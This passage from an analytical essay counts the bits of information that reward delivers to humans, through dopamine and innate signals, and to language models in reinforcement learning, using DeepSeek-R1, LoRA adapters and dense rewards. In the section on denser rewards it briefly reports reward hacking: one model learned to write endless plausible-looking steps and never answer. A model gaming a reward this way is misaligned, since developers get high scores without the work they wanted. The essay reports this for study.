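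The errors are useful because they distribute credit for the result among individual moves. If the program blunders on move 12, its estimate drops at once, and it can correct its play without waiting to see whether it loses. It can recognise the blunder only because it learned from earlier games which positions tend to lose. Some methods of training language models similarly estimate how much each token contributed to a final score.

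The program learned its values from rewards, so the errors do contain reward information, but that information comes from past games. A lifetime count already includes the results of those games from when they arrived, so adding every later error that depended on them would count them twice.

New sensory evidence can also change the value. A chess opponent may make an unexpected move, for example, and the program's estimate falls as soon as it sees the board. Before the next situation is known, the information in the error has a higher limit:

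H(error | V, s_t) ≤ H(s_t+1 | V, s_t) + H(r_t | V, s_t, s_t+1)

The part that depends on s_t+1 comes through the senses, and the part that depends on r_t comes from innate reward circuits.

Suppose an ice-cream van comes on one day in ten, at random, and a child who hears the jingle is 99% sure of getting an ice cream. Hearing or not hearing the jingle gives the child 0.47 bits a day. Finding out whether they get the ice cream adds 0.08 bits on days when the van comes, which averages 0.008 bits a day. If the van had no jingle, getting or not getting the ice cream would carry nearly all of the 0.47 bits. Learning what the jingle means has therefore moved about 98% of the information from the ice cream to the jingle.

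Much the same was true of the bidding monkeys. If the three pictures were equally common, seeing which one had appeared gave the monkey 1.58 bits. The dopamine response that followed combined this information with what the monkey already knew about the juice and how much it wanted some.

The striatum may still learn something from the dopamine signal that it could not easily get any other way, even if another part of the brain already has that information. So the capacity of dopamine neurons is relevant to how well the brain can use what it knows, but not to how much innate reward it has received.

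### Errors when nothing happens

The absence of an event can carry information about reward. Nio and Timmann (2026), in *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, studied people who expected something unpleasant that did not come. The ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons, interacted with the cerebellum at those moments, which supports the idea that relief from an expected harm acts like a positive prediction error.

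Here r_t is zero, but the person expected a different value. The estimates for pain and food already include bumps that did not hurt and meals that did not taste good, because entropy is calculated over both outcomes.

An error may also arise without new information from outside the animal. Dopamine often rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it expects, which researchers call ramping, even though a fully expected approach should produce hardly any error.

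The Russian news site Gazeta.ru's *Ученые разгадали одну из давних загадок человеческого мозга* (2026) describes a computational model, published in the journal *eLife*, that offers an explanation. The model has a fast learning system in the frontal cortex, which builds mental maps and makes inferences from them, and a slow one linked to the basal ganglia, which gradually learns the value of each situation. The fast system detects that the reward is near before the slow one does. The gap between the two systems grows along the route, and the dopamine signal grows with it.

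For example, someone who hears that a familiar café has started giving away cake can work out that every street leading there is now worth more. The slow system still has the old values, so each step towards the café could produce a positive error. All those errors come from one piece of news and a map the person already had. The model predicts that a change in the reward will immediately alter dopamine signals along every path to it, and that the ramp will flatten after long training as the slow system catches up.

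### Fewer rewards, same amount of learning

The number of rewards is also a poor guide to how much an animal learns from them. In the temporal-difference rule, the learner multiplies each error by a learning rate, which can vary. Simoens and Verguts (2026) report in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* that people adjust their learning rates on both a fast and a slow time scale. The same prediction error may therefore change a person's expectations much more at some times than at others.

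An animal can ignore the error. In Bayer and Glimcher's experiment, the neurons kept signalling errors, but the monkeys did not seem to use them to choose how long to wait on the next trial. They changed the delay most after getting no reward, when the neurons' firing carried no information about earlier rewards. The monkeys had practised the task a great deal and may have been following a fixed strategy.

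*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic reason why counting rewards can mislead. In the study, mice learned that a sound came before a sip of sugar water. Nautilus' *New Theory of Learning Upends the Lessons of Pavlov’s Dog* (2026) reports that some mice got a pairing every 30 to 60 seconds and others every 5 to 10 minutes, yet both groups learned at the same pace. The mice with longer gaps also started releasing dopamine in anticipation after fewer pairings.

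The amount learned from each reward grew in proportion to the time since the last one, as PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* explains. If the amount learned from each reward is k × T, where T is the number of seconds between rewards, then the 3,600/T rewards in an hour produce 3,600 × k of learning, regardless of T. An hour contains 80 rewards if they are 45 seconds apart and 8 if they are seven and a half minutes apart, so each of the 8 must produce ten times as much learning.

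Rarer rewards are more surprising, but the difference in surprise is too small to explain this. For a mouse that knew only the average rate, the timing of rewards to the nearest second would carry:

| Time between rewards | Rewards an hour | Bits per reward | Bits an hour | Relative learning per reward | Relative learning an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 80 | 6.9 | 550 | 1 | 1 |
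| 7.5 minutes | 8 | 10.3 | 82 | 10 | 1 |

Each rare reward carries about 1.5 times as much information as a frequent one but produces ten times as much learning. Over an hour, frequent rewards deliver nearly seven times as many bits as rare ones but produce no more learning.

In another version of the experiment, the sounds came 60 seconds apart, but one group of mice got sugar water only 10% of the time. Nautilus reports that these mice also needed fewer trials before they released dopamine, whether or not a reward followed. So the gap between rewards seems to matter even when the gap between sounds is short.

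Vijay Namboodiri, who led the research with Burke, told PsyPost that the team had expected its first experiments to disprove the prediction. If the result also holds for children, giving them twice as many treats in an afternoon might teach them no more about what earns a treat. A painful bump that happens once every few hours might teach them more than we would expect from its 15 bits.

This must have limits. The mice were learning one simple association, and the gaps ranged from half a minute to ten minutes. If a reward came only once a year, an animal would have to learn an enormous amount from it to make up for its rarity. The result also concerns what an animal learns from a reward, and more rewards might still help it learn about many different things.

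### Rival theories of dopamine

With a constant learning rate, the temporal-difference rule predicts that mice given ten times as many rewards should learn much faster. The rule can fit the spacing result if the learning rate rises with the time between rewards, but it does not explain why the rate would rise.

Namboodiri's group favours a theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). As *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes it, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal looks back through its memory of recent events for a possible cause. It will miss much earlier causes if its memory fades too soon, and make false connections if its memory lasts too long. The best length depends on how often events occur, so an animal should keep a longer record when they are rare.

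In one experiment in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran along a virtual hallway to get sugar. The dopamine response at the start of the hallway was larger when the gaps between runs were long, and dopamine ramped up along the way only when the gaps were short. These results fit a theory in which animals adjust to the timing of events. In the model with fast and slow learning systems, ramps instead come from the difference between two estimates of value.

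Evidence also supports the temporal-difference account. In one experiment, the dopamine response to a cue shrank when extra rewards came without a cue, but not when a different cue preceded them. ANCCR did not predict this difference, but a temporal-difference model did, provided it also tracked the time between trials. Other researchers have proposed that dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, or that it controls how quickly an animal learns.

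The choice between these theories matters much less for estimating how much innate information reaches people than for estimating how much they learn from each reward. In all of the theories, dopamine neurons respond to events that the senses or innate circuits have already detected, and processing those signals cannot add information about the world.

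## How many bits reward delivers in language-model training

Rewards are much easier to count for a language model than for a person. Developers decide how many attempts the model makes and how to grade them, and some publish the numbers. As with dopamine signals, processing a grade adds no information to it.

### One update, step by step

The standard methods are versions of the policy gradient. A language model's policy is the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, and training adjusts these to make attempts with better grades more likely.

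The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model and trained it purely by reinforcement learning, on problems in maths, coding and logic, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each update had four steps:

1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in all. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.
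2. A checking program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases.
3. The training program compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the weights to make every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely in attempts with a negative one.

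Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model keep training stable.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake on line 3, corrects it on line 9 and reaches the right answer, the update makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the attempt. These effects tend to cancel out over many attempts, because mistakes occur more often in attempts that fail. After 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

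The useful information per question is at most the number of attempts the model makes multiplied by the entropy of one grade. The model writes the attempts itself, and the grades determine only which of them to encourage and how strongly. Without their grades, the attempts contain no useful signal about the task, as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. The limit applies even though a single update can change billions of weights.

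DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. This reward could add at most one more bit per attempt, but it soon adds very little because a model that has learned the format gets it almost every time.

### What one grade is worth

Under the entropy formula, a pass-or-fail grade carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. If the model passes one time in a hundred, the grade carries 0.08 bits on average, and about four-fifths of that comes from the rare successes. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the same formula to groups of eight attempts. A group with two passes yields 0.81 bits per attempt, and a group with one pass yields 0.54.

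Comparing attempts within a group wastes some of this information. If all the attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward and contribute nothing to the update. The chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. *ContextRL* (2026) describes this as an information bottleneck. At a pass rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success.

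Developers therefore try to choose tasks of medium difficulty. The default method in *ProRL Agent* (2026) leaves out tasks that the model always or never solves. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a model to plan for robots, gets no training data from a task if all six attempts receive the same reward.

Even 1 bit per attempt is a high estimate for a maths question with one right answer, because attempts that reach the same answer must get the same grade. If 16 attempts produce only three different answers, the grades can show which of the three is right or that none of them is. There are four possibilities, so the whole group delivers at most 2 bits. If all 16 answers differ, the limit is about 4.1 bits, or a quarter of a bit per attempt.

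### The comparison with pretraining

In the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares the information available per token in the two kinds of training. A model like GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, so identifying the next one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining it is only about 3, because the model can predict much of the text from what came before.

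In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets one grade, so the grade supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. If the task takes a million tokens, the grade supplies less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining at 3 bits per token therefore supplies at least 30,000 times as much per token in the first case and 3 million times as much in the second.

The gap can also widen during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to reason for longer. If answers become 20 times as long and the pass rate stays the same, the reward delivers a twentieth as much information per token.

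The length of an attempt is only half of the problem, as this formula shows:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In pretraining every token is a sample, whereas in reinforcement learning a sample is a complete attempt, so long attempts reduce the first factor. The second factor depends on how likely the model already is to be right. The table compares the two kinds of training for a question with a one-token answer:

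| Model's chance of being right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Seeing the right answer is at least as informative on average as seeing a grade, because anyone who sees the answer can also tell whether their own guess was right. The last row seems to favour grades only because the 0.15 bits is the surprise when the model's favourite answer turns out to be correct, while the 0.47 bits also includes the cases in which it is wrong.

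The top rows show why reinforcement learning is a poor way to start training. Suppose each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, as the scaling of language models suggests. A model that improves from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then spends three-quarters of its training below 1%, where a grade carries less than about 0.08 bits. Pretraining gets the model past this stage by showing it the answers.

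Ord warns that all these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Much of the text in pretraining is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the skills developers train, but little breadth. For example, DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

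### The size of a whole run

Rewards from 10 million pass-or-fail attempts deliver at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos. If the model passes only a tenth of the time, the limit falls to 4.7 million bits. Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply about 30 trillion bits from pretraining, or 3 million times the 10-million-bit limit.

Published runs are mostly smaller than this. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. For *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a student project at Stanford, Gernitis trained a small model for 100 updates of 16 attempts each. The table gives the most information each run could have delivered if every attempt received one pass-or-fail grade.

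| Run | Attempts | Most it could deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Gernitis, one run on maths problems | 1,600 | 200 bytes |
| *AgenticRoboRL*, six rounds of robot tasks | 2,304 | 288 bytes |
| Morris and colleagues, primary-school maths problems | 90,000 | 11 kilobytes |
| Thinking Machines, harder maths problems | 320,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 670 kilobytes |
| Worked example | 10 million | 1.25 megabytes |

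The most surprising result comes from the smallest run, in which at most 1,600 bits of reward raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 37.5% to about 52%, averaged over several versions of the run. The exact gain is uncertain because the test had only 100 problems. Before training, the model could already solve 53.5% of a larger set of problems when given four tries at each. The reward seems mainly to have made the model produce on its first try answers it could already reach within a few tries.

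Current systems could handle larger runs. NVIDIA used a batch size of 8,192 for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 16 attempts per question. If the batch size counts attempts rather than questions, ten million attempts would take about 1,200 updates.

### How few numbers the training needs to change

If reward delivers so few bits, a model should need little space to store what it learns from them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can be used to test this. Developers freeze the model's original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter. Each large grid of weights, W, becomes W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling constant and B and A are thin grids with far fewer entries. The rank is the width of the thin grids, so a rank-1 adapter is the smallest of this kind.

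Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with full training, in which every weight can change, and searched for the best learning rate for each. In supervised learning on large datasets, small adapters fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full training. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to hold 320,000 bits.

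Morris and colleagues cut the number of trainable numbers much further by making all the adapters in a model share a few of them. Fixed random grids translate these shared numbers into changes throughout the network. They trained a model with about 7.6 billion weights on 7,500 primary-school maths problems. The model went through the set three times, making four attempts at each problem each time.

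| Trained numbers | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run's 90,000 grades could have delivered up to 90,000 bits, but the model cannot have absorbed more than 208. Training 13 numbers on harder problems raised the average score on a wider set of maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%.

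Much of the gain from 76% to 91% on the primary-school problems may reflect how the model responds to the test's instructions rather than how well it reasons. The same untrained model scores 76% in one of the paper's experiments but 88.2% in results that Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. They also suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and have to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers. The tests covered only maths, and some of the problems may have resembled text in this model family's pretraining. A second family, Llama, needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance.

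Gernitis questioned whether the size of an adapter measures the information in rewards. If it does, a denser reward should need a larger adapter. Gernitis tested adapters of five ranks, and full training, with rewards given once per attempt, once per reasoning step or once per token. Each combination was run three times, for 54 runs in total. Rank 1 was enough for all three rewards, and Gernitis concluded that the limit comes from how training proceeds, not from how much information the rewards contain.

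These runs may have been too short to test the claim that reward delivers few bits. Even with a reward for every token, 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens come to fewer than 2.5 million rewards, many of them predictable. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million trainable numbers, so it might have had room for all the useful information in those rewards. Small adapters show that a model can improve at maths without storing much, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

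### Few bits, but aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten, even though its few bits per token suggest that it should hardly work. Some researchers explain this by the relevance of those bits to the task. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, including names, spelling and turns of phrase, so most of its bits are irrelevant to solving a given problem. A grade carries at most one bit, but it directly measures whether the model succeeded.

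Morris and colleagues argue that a model that sees a single worked solution can't tell which features made it correct, so it has to learn the writer's habits along with the useful method. When the model sees many graded attempts, the useful features appear more often in those that pass, while irrelevant features appear equally often in passing and failing attempts. This could explain why training 13 parameters was enough for reinforcement learning but not for supervised learning.

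*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) offers some support from a larger system. NVIDIA found that reinforcement learning, even after a fairly short run, matched or beat heavy supervised training in every area tested. But the reinforcement learning began from a model that had already had supervised training, so the result shows what a little reward adds to such a model, not what reward can do alone.

Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation gives it a target for every token. This is weak evidence that a few relevant bits help more than many less relevant ones, because both methods provide the same new information. The model wrote the tokens itself, so it learns only which attempts passed, which is at most one bit per attempt. The difference in results must come from how the methods use that information; for example,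 imitation ignores the failed attempts.

The argument about aim also depends on the model having learned most of its abilities in pretraining. A few bits of reward can select a method of solving equations that the model already uses one time in ten, but the model couldn't learn English from them. This agrees with the table of pass rates and with the optimists' hope that a little reward could pick out a concept the model already has. It also means a bit of reward and a bit of pretraining are not interchangeable, so the ratio of 3 million to one is a poor guide to their relative importance.

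### Denser rewards

By 2026, developers had many ways to give a model more feedback than a single pass-or-fail grade per attempt. These methods increase the number of bits delivered only if they add information that neither the model nor the outcome already contained. Some only spread the outcome over more tokens.

Preference comparisons can bring in outside information. Someone chooses the better of two answers, which provides at most 1 bit. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and it can grade as many new answers as they like. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek collected 66,000 comparisons and labelled another 106,000 answers as safe or unsafe, which provided at most 172,000 bits. However, an earlier DeepSeek model made the comparisons, so much of the information came from within the same family of models, and a person's choices would have added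 more.

A reward model's later grades also draw on its own pretraining, and they may contain mistakes that the language model learns to exploit. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers wanted.

Step-by-step grading scores each stage of the reasoning. It adds information if the scores come from a person, or from a model with information the trained model lacks. In Gernitis's experiment, a separate model scored how plausible each step looked without access to the correct answer. This produced many extra grades, but they didn't measure whether the trained model solved the problem. Accuracy peaked at about 48% and then fell to zero, because the trained model learned to write more and more steps and never gave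 an answer. DeepSeek avoided grading models of this kind for reasoning tasks, also because of reward hacking.

Rubrics divide a task into separate requirements. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for tasks that use software tools is mainly the share of required criteria that the model meets, with deductions for breaking rules. The checks bring in outside information, but combining them into one number loses much of it. The results of ten independent criteria, each with a 50% chance of being met, carry 10 bits, while the number met carries 2.7 bits.

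Applying a pass threshold discards even more information. The benchmark MCP-Atlas scores each claim in an answer separately and passes the answer if the average reaches 0.75. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that further training kept raising the average scores without improving the official pass rate. A pass-or-fail reward would not have reflected that progress.

Learned critics mostly redistribute the outcome. A critic estimates the chance of eventual success after each token, much as the chess program's learned value does after each move. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) derives the ideal credit for a token from these chances:

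new probability of token = old probability × (chance of success after token / chance of success before it)

If a token raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, training should make that token 1.5 times as likely. The change in chance shows exactly where the attempt improved, but the chances all come from outcomes, so they add no outside information. The method DeepSeek used compares attempts at the same question instead of using a critic.

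Distillation from a teacher can deliver much more information, because the teacher scores every token and may contain information the student lacks. As the student writes, the teacher, a stronger model, assigns a probability to each token the student chose. The reward for the token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, so a token to which the teacher gives 50% and the student 10% gets a positive reward. *SRPO* (2026) reports that methods of this kind can reach the same performance in 10 to 100 times fewer updates than training on a single final reward.

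More signals don't guarantee more useful information. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) found that a teacher's feedback on one token per attempt was enough to improve reasoning, which suggests that much of the feedback on the other tokens was unnecessary. In Gernitis's runs, the teacher's feedback raised accuracy to only about 43%, compared with 52% for outcome rewards. The feedback trained the student to resemble the teacher, whereas the outcome reward depended directly on getting the answer right.

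A model can also act as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the model learns to revise an attempt once it knows whether the attempt passed, and the revised probabilities become a reward for every token. This can locate a mistake, but without an outside teacher, the only new information is still the pass-or-fail grade. Similarly, *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that when a model is shown one of its own correct attempts, the correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was good. So when *SRPO* counts the bits from self-distillation by the number of tokens, it measures the size of the training signal rather than the amount of new information in it.

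This changes if the self-teacher sees feedback from elsewhere. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes methods that use error messages from a compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run. A message that identifies a missing bracket on line 40 contains much more information than "fail", and it helps even if every attempt has failed.

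### What developers use in 2026

Training still commonly gives a model a single grade at the end of each attempt. *ReCo* (2026) calls pass-or-fail rewards standard for mathematical reasoning, but notes that many other tasks provide partial credit or feedback along the way. *ROSE* (2026) describes systems in which a model takes many actions and receives one number at the end. *Miles v0.1* (2026), software for large-scale training, is built around methods that compare attempts at the same question.

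Developers often combine this with other rewards, as NVIDIA has in its published methods. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model first on tasks that a program could check, then on longer software projects, and finally on human preferences. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used checking programs and reward models in the same stage, then developed specialised teacher models from the result. Other large companies publish much less about their training, so NVIDIA's mixture may not be typical.

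The choice of reward can change the total by a factor of a thousand. Over ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, pass-or-fail grades deliver at most 10 million bits, and total scores from the ten-part rubric deliver at most 27 million. If a teacher's response to each token carried 0.1 bits of new information, a figure invented for illustration, the responses would deliver 10 billion bits.

Whether the last figure should count as reward is debatable. A teacher that shows which token it would prefer at every point is more like an older sister whose speech a child copies than like a biscuit or a smack. By the definition used for children, most of the information from such a teacher would count as imitation, and the reward total for a model trained this way would stay in the millions of bits.

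## A lifetime total, and the comparison with language models

A developer can count a model's graded attempts and multiply by the information in one grade. The nearest equivalent for a person is to estimate how surprising each kind of innate signal is and add up the results. Many of the inputs are guesses, so a low, a middle and a high estimate are more useful than a single total.

### Adding up the channels

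For pain, the low estimate assumes one unexpected knock a day for life. The middle estimate is 20,000 bits a year, roughly what a child gets from bumps in day care, or an adult from a daily knock and some slowly changing aches. The high estimate assumes a small unexpected twinge every ten minutes.

For taste, the low estimate counts only the first mouthful of each dish or drink. The middle estimate counts all 300 mouthfuls a day but assumes the eater can predict most of them. The high estimate treats every mouthful as a complete surprise.

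The middle estimate for signals from inside the body assumes ten quantities, such as temperature and thirst, each with a one-in-ten chance of changing unexpectedly every ten minutes. The low estimate treats the ten as a single quantity, since one illness can disturb them all at once. The high estimate gives each of the ten the same one-in-ten chance every minute.

The low estimate for social cues covers only people arriving and leaving. The middle estimate covers smiles, laughter, friendly touch and warmer voices in conversation. The high estimate includes all the approval people recognise through learned concepts, such as praise or a good mark.

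| Bits over 80 years, unless stated | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 500,000 | 1.6 million | 30 million |
| Taste | 220,000 | 890,000 | 20 million |
| Signals from inside the body | 1.6 million | 16 million | 160 million |
| Social cues | 1.3 million | 14 million | 51 million |
| Dopamine, on top of the rows above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total event information | 3.6 million | 32 million | 260 million |
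| Event information per waking second | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.15 |
| Channel capacity | 10 billion | 5 trillion | 19 million billion |
| Channel capacity per waking second | 6 | 3,000 | 11 million |

The middle total is 4 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. That is 1,100 bits a day, or slightly more than one bit per waking minute.

Dopamine adds nothing to the event information, because the rows for pain, taste, the body and social cues already include the rewards that dopamine neurons respond to.

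Dopamine does matter for channel capacity, where the low figure is for a single dopamine number with four levels and the middle figure is for 1,000 independent dopamine signals. The high figure is for incoming nerves: 10 million bits a second from the pain fibres, 1 million from the vagus nerves and 50,000 from the taste buds. Adding the dopamine figures to the nerve figures would again count information twice, since much of it passes through both.

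Even the high estimate of event information is only about a fortieth of the lowest capacity. So the small number of surprises that feel good or bad seems to limit the total, rather than the hardware.

Adding the four channels assumes that they deliver independent information. But one stomach bug can cause cramps, nausea, loss of appetite and sympathy from family, and the table counts each of these separately. Each column's total is therefore probably somewhat too high, given that column's assumptions.

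### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the middle total is.

| Change to the middle estimate | New lifetime total |
|---|---|
| None | 32 million |
| Each bodily quantity can change unexpectedly every minute | 176 million |
| Approval recognised through learned concepts counts too | 69 million |
| A small twinge comes every ten minutes | 60 million |
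| Every mouthful is a complete surprise | 51 million |
| Speakers are 99% sure how others will react | 21 million |
| The ten bodily quantities change as one | 18 million |
| Pain is timed to the minute instead of the second | 31 million |

The total depends most on how often a person's hunger, temperature or bladder fullness changes in a way their brain did not expect. This is also one of the least certain assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured it. The best-measured input is the rate at which children hurt themselves, but it has little effect on the total because painful incidents make up such a small part of it.

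Counting learned approval roughly doubles the total, which is a modest effect beside the uncertainty about the body.

All these changes together affect the total less than confusing event information with capacity would. Adding even the smallest dopamine capacity to the middle estimate would give 10 billion bits instead of 32 million.

### The guess of 3 bits a second

The only explicit figure for how fast reward delivers information to humans seems to be the online commenter's guess of 3 bits a second. The commenter listed kinds of human learning in order of falling rate: megabytes a second for early vision, kilobytes a second for the brain's most compressed picture of a scene, 10 bits a second for conscious decisions, 3 bits a second for reward feedback through dopamine, and bits per minute or per hour for success at whole tasks.

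Three bits a second over 1.7 billion waking seconds comes to about 5 billion bits, or 630 megabytes, which is about 160 times the middle estimate in the table. The rate is a guess, and the commenter gave no measurement or calculation for it.

Innate signals alone could reach 3 bits a second only if a person felt a completely unpredictable sensation more than once every second, all day, and graded each one as finely as people grade musical tones. That seems impossible in an ordinary life.

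But the guess is reasonable for dopamine. It is half the capacity of a single dopamine number that can take four levels, and the commenter was describing a signal that evaluates a person's actions as they happen. Much of the information in such a signal comes from the senses.

The commenter's figure for success at whole tasks is closer to the quantity in the table. The middle estimate, 69 bits an hour, falls within the commenter's range of bits per minute or hour. The two may agree partly by luck, since innate signals such as thirst and pain differ from success at tasks. Even so, someone who quotes "3 bits a second" as the amount of new reward a person receives is probably using the wrong figure from the list.

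### One comparison in three units

Whether people get more reward than language models depends on the unit. The table uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero for the training run and a pass-or-fail grade after 10,000 tokens for the rates. It assumes the model writes 5 tokens a second, roughly an ordinary reading speed, and a person makes 5,000 decisions a day.

| Unit | Person, low | Person, middle | Person, high | 3-bit guess | Language model |
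|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime or training run | 3.6 million | 32 million | 260 million | 5 billion | at most 5.3 million |
| Second | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.15 | 3 | at most 0.0005 |
| Decision | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 35 | at most 1 |

On the middle estimate, a person gets 6 times as much reward information in a lifetime as the model got in its training run. The person gets nearly 40 times as much per second, but only a fifth as much per decision.

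At the middle rate, a person takes about 13 years to receive 5.3 million bits, the most a model can receive in one training run. On the low estimate, a person doesn't receive that many in a lifetime. The comparison slightly favours the model, because its limit assumes that it passes exactly half its attempts, while the estimates for people already allow for predictable rewards. If the model passed only a tenth of its attempts, its limit would fall to 2.5 million bits.

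Developers can choose how long a training run lasts, whereas people have little control over how long they live. Ten million attempts would give a model as much reward information as a person gets in 25 years. If a teacher model supplied a tenth of a bit per token, the same attempts would deliver twice the lifetime total calculated from the 3-bit guess.

At 5 tokens a second, a language model's 0.0001 bits of reward per token comes to 0.0005 bits a second. The guess of 3 bits a second for humans is 6,000 times higher, but painful incidents in day care supply only 0.0013 bits a second, less than three times the model's rate. Whether human reward seems far richer than a model's or about as sparse therefore depends on which estimate is used.

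The speed of 5 tokens a second is also arbitrary. It is about a reader's pace, but a computer can write faster and make many attempts at once. If each of the 512 attempts in one DeepSeek update ran at 100 tokens a second, together they would receive about 5 bits of reward a second, more than the commenter's guess for a person. But on a much longer task, a model that gets one grade after a million tokens receives only 0.000005 bits a second at the reader's pace, nearly 4,000 times less than the middle estimate for a person.

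The decision is the hardest unit to define. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, note that people perform thousands of short "microtasks" a day, and that making tea takes 45 of them. The figure of 5,000 decisions comes from that loose description. The table counts a model's complete attempt as one decision, so the model receives up to one bit per decision.

If a decision is instead a single yes-or-no choice, a person can make about ten a second, which is how Meister explained the pair's estimate of human speed to The Transmitter. Reward then gives the person about 0.002 bits per decision on the middle estimate. If each of the model's tokens also counts as one decision, the model gets 0.0001 bits per decision, about a twentieth as much as the person, which reverses the result under the previous definition.

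The most natural comparison may be between one remark in a conversation and one complete answer from a model. If one remark in ten draws a smile or a laugh, the listener's reaction carries 0.47 bits, the same as the grade on an answer from a model that passes one attempt in ten. The model's answer may be thousands of words long, though, while the remark is only a few.

### Ten bits a second

Even if people get more reward than language models, reward could still be a tiny part of what they learn from. It is clearly a tiny part for language models, because pretraining supplies about 3 million times as much information as 10 million pass-or-fail grades. Whether the same is true of people depends on how much information they take in by other means.

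The low end of the range comes from the Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister, who estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes each key. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

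They find similar rates in very different activities. One record-setting competitor studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second. People who memorise binary digits for five minutes, or press a key to match a flashing light, manage about 5 bits a second.

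Some of Zheng and Meister's figures are higher, at 28–45 bits a second for reading, 30–50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. They argue that the speech figure is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites the same 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech, but only about 13 for the words. So 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

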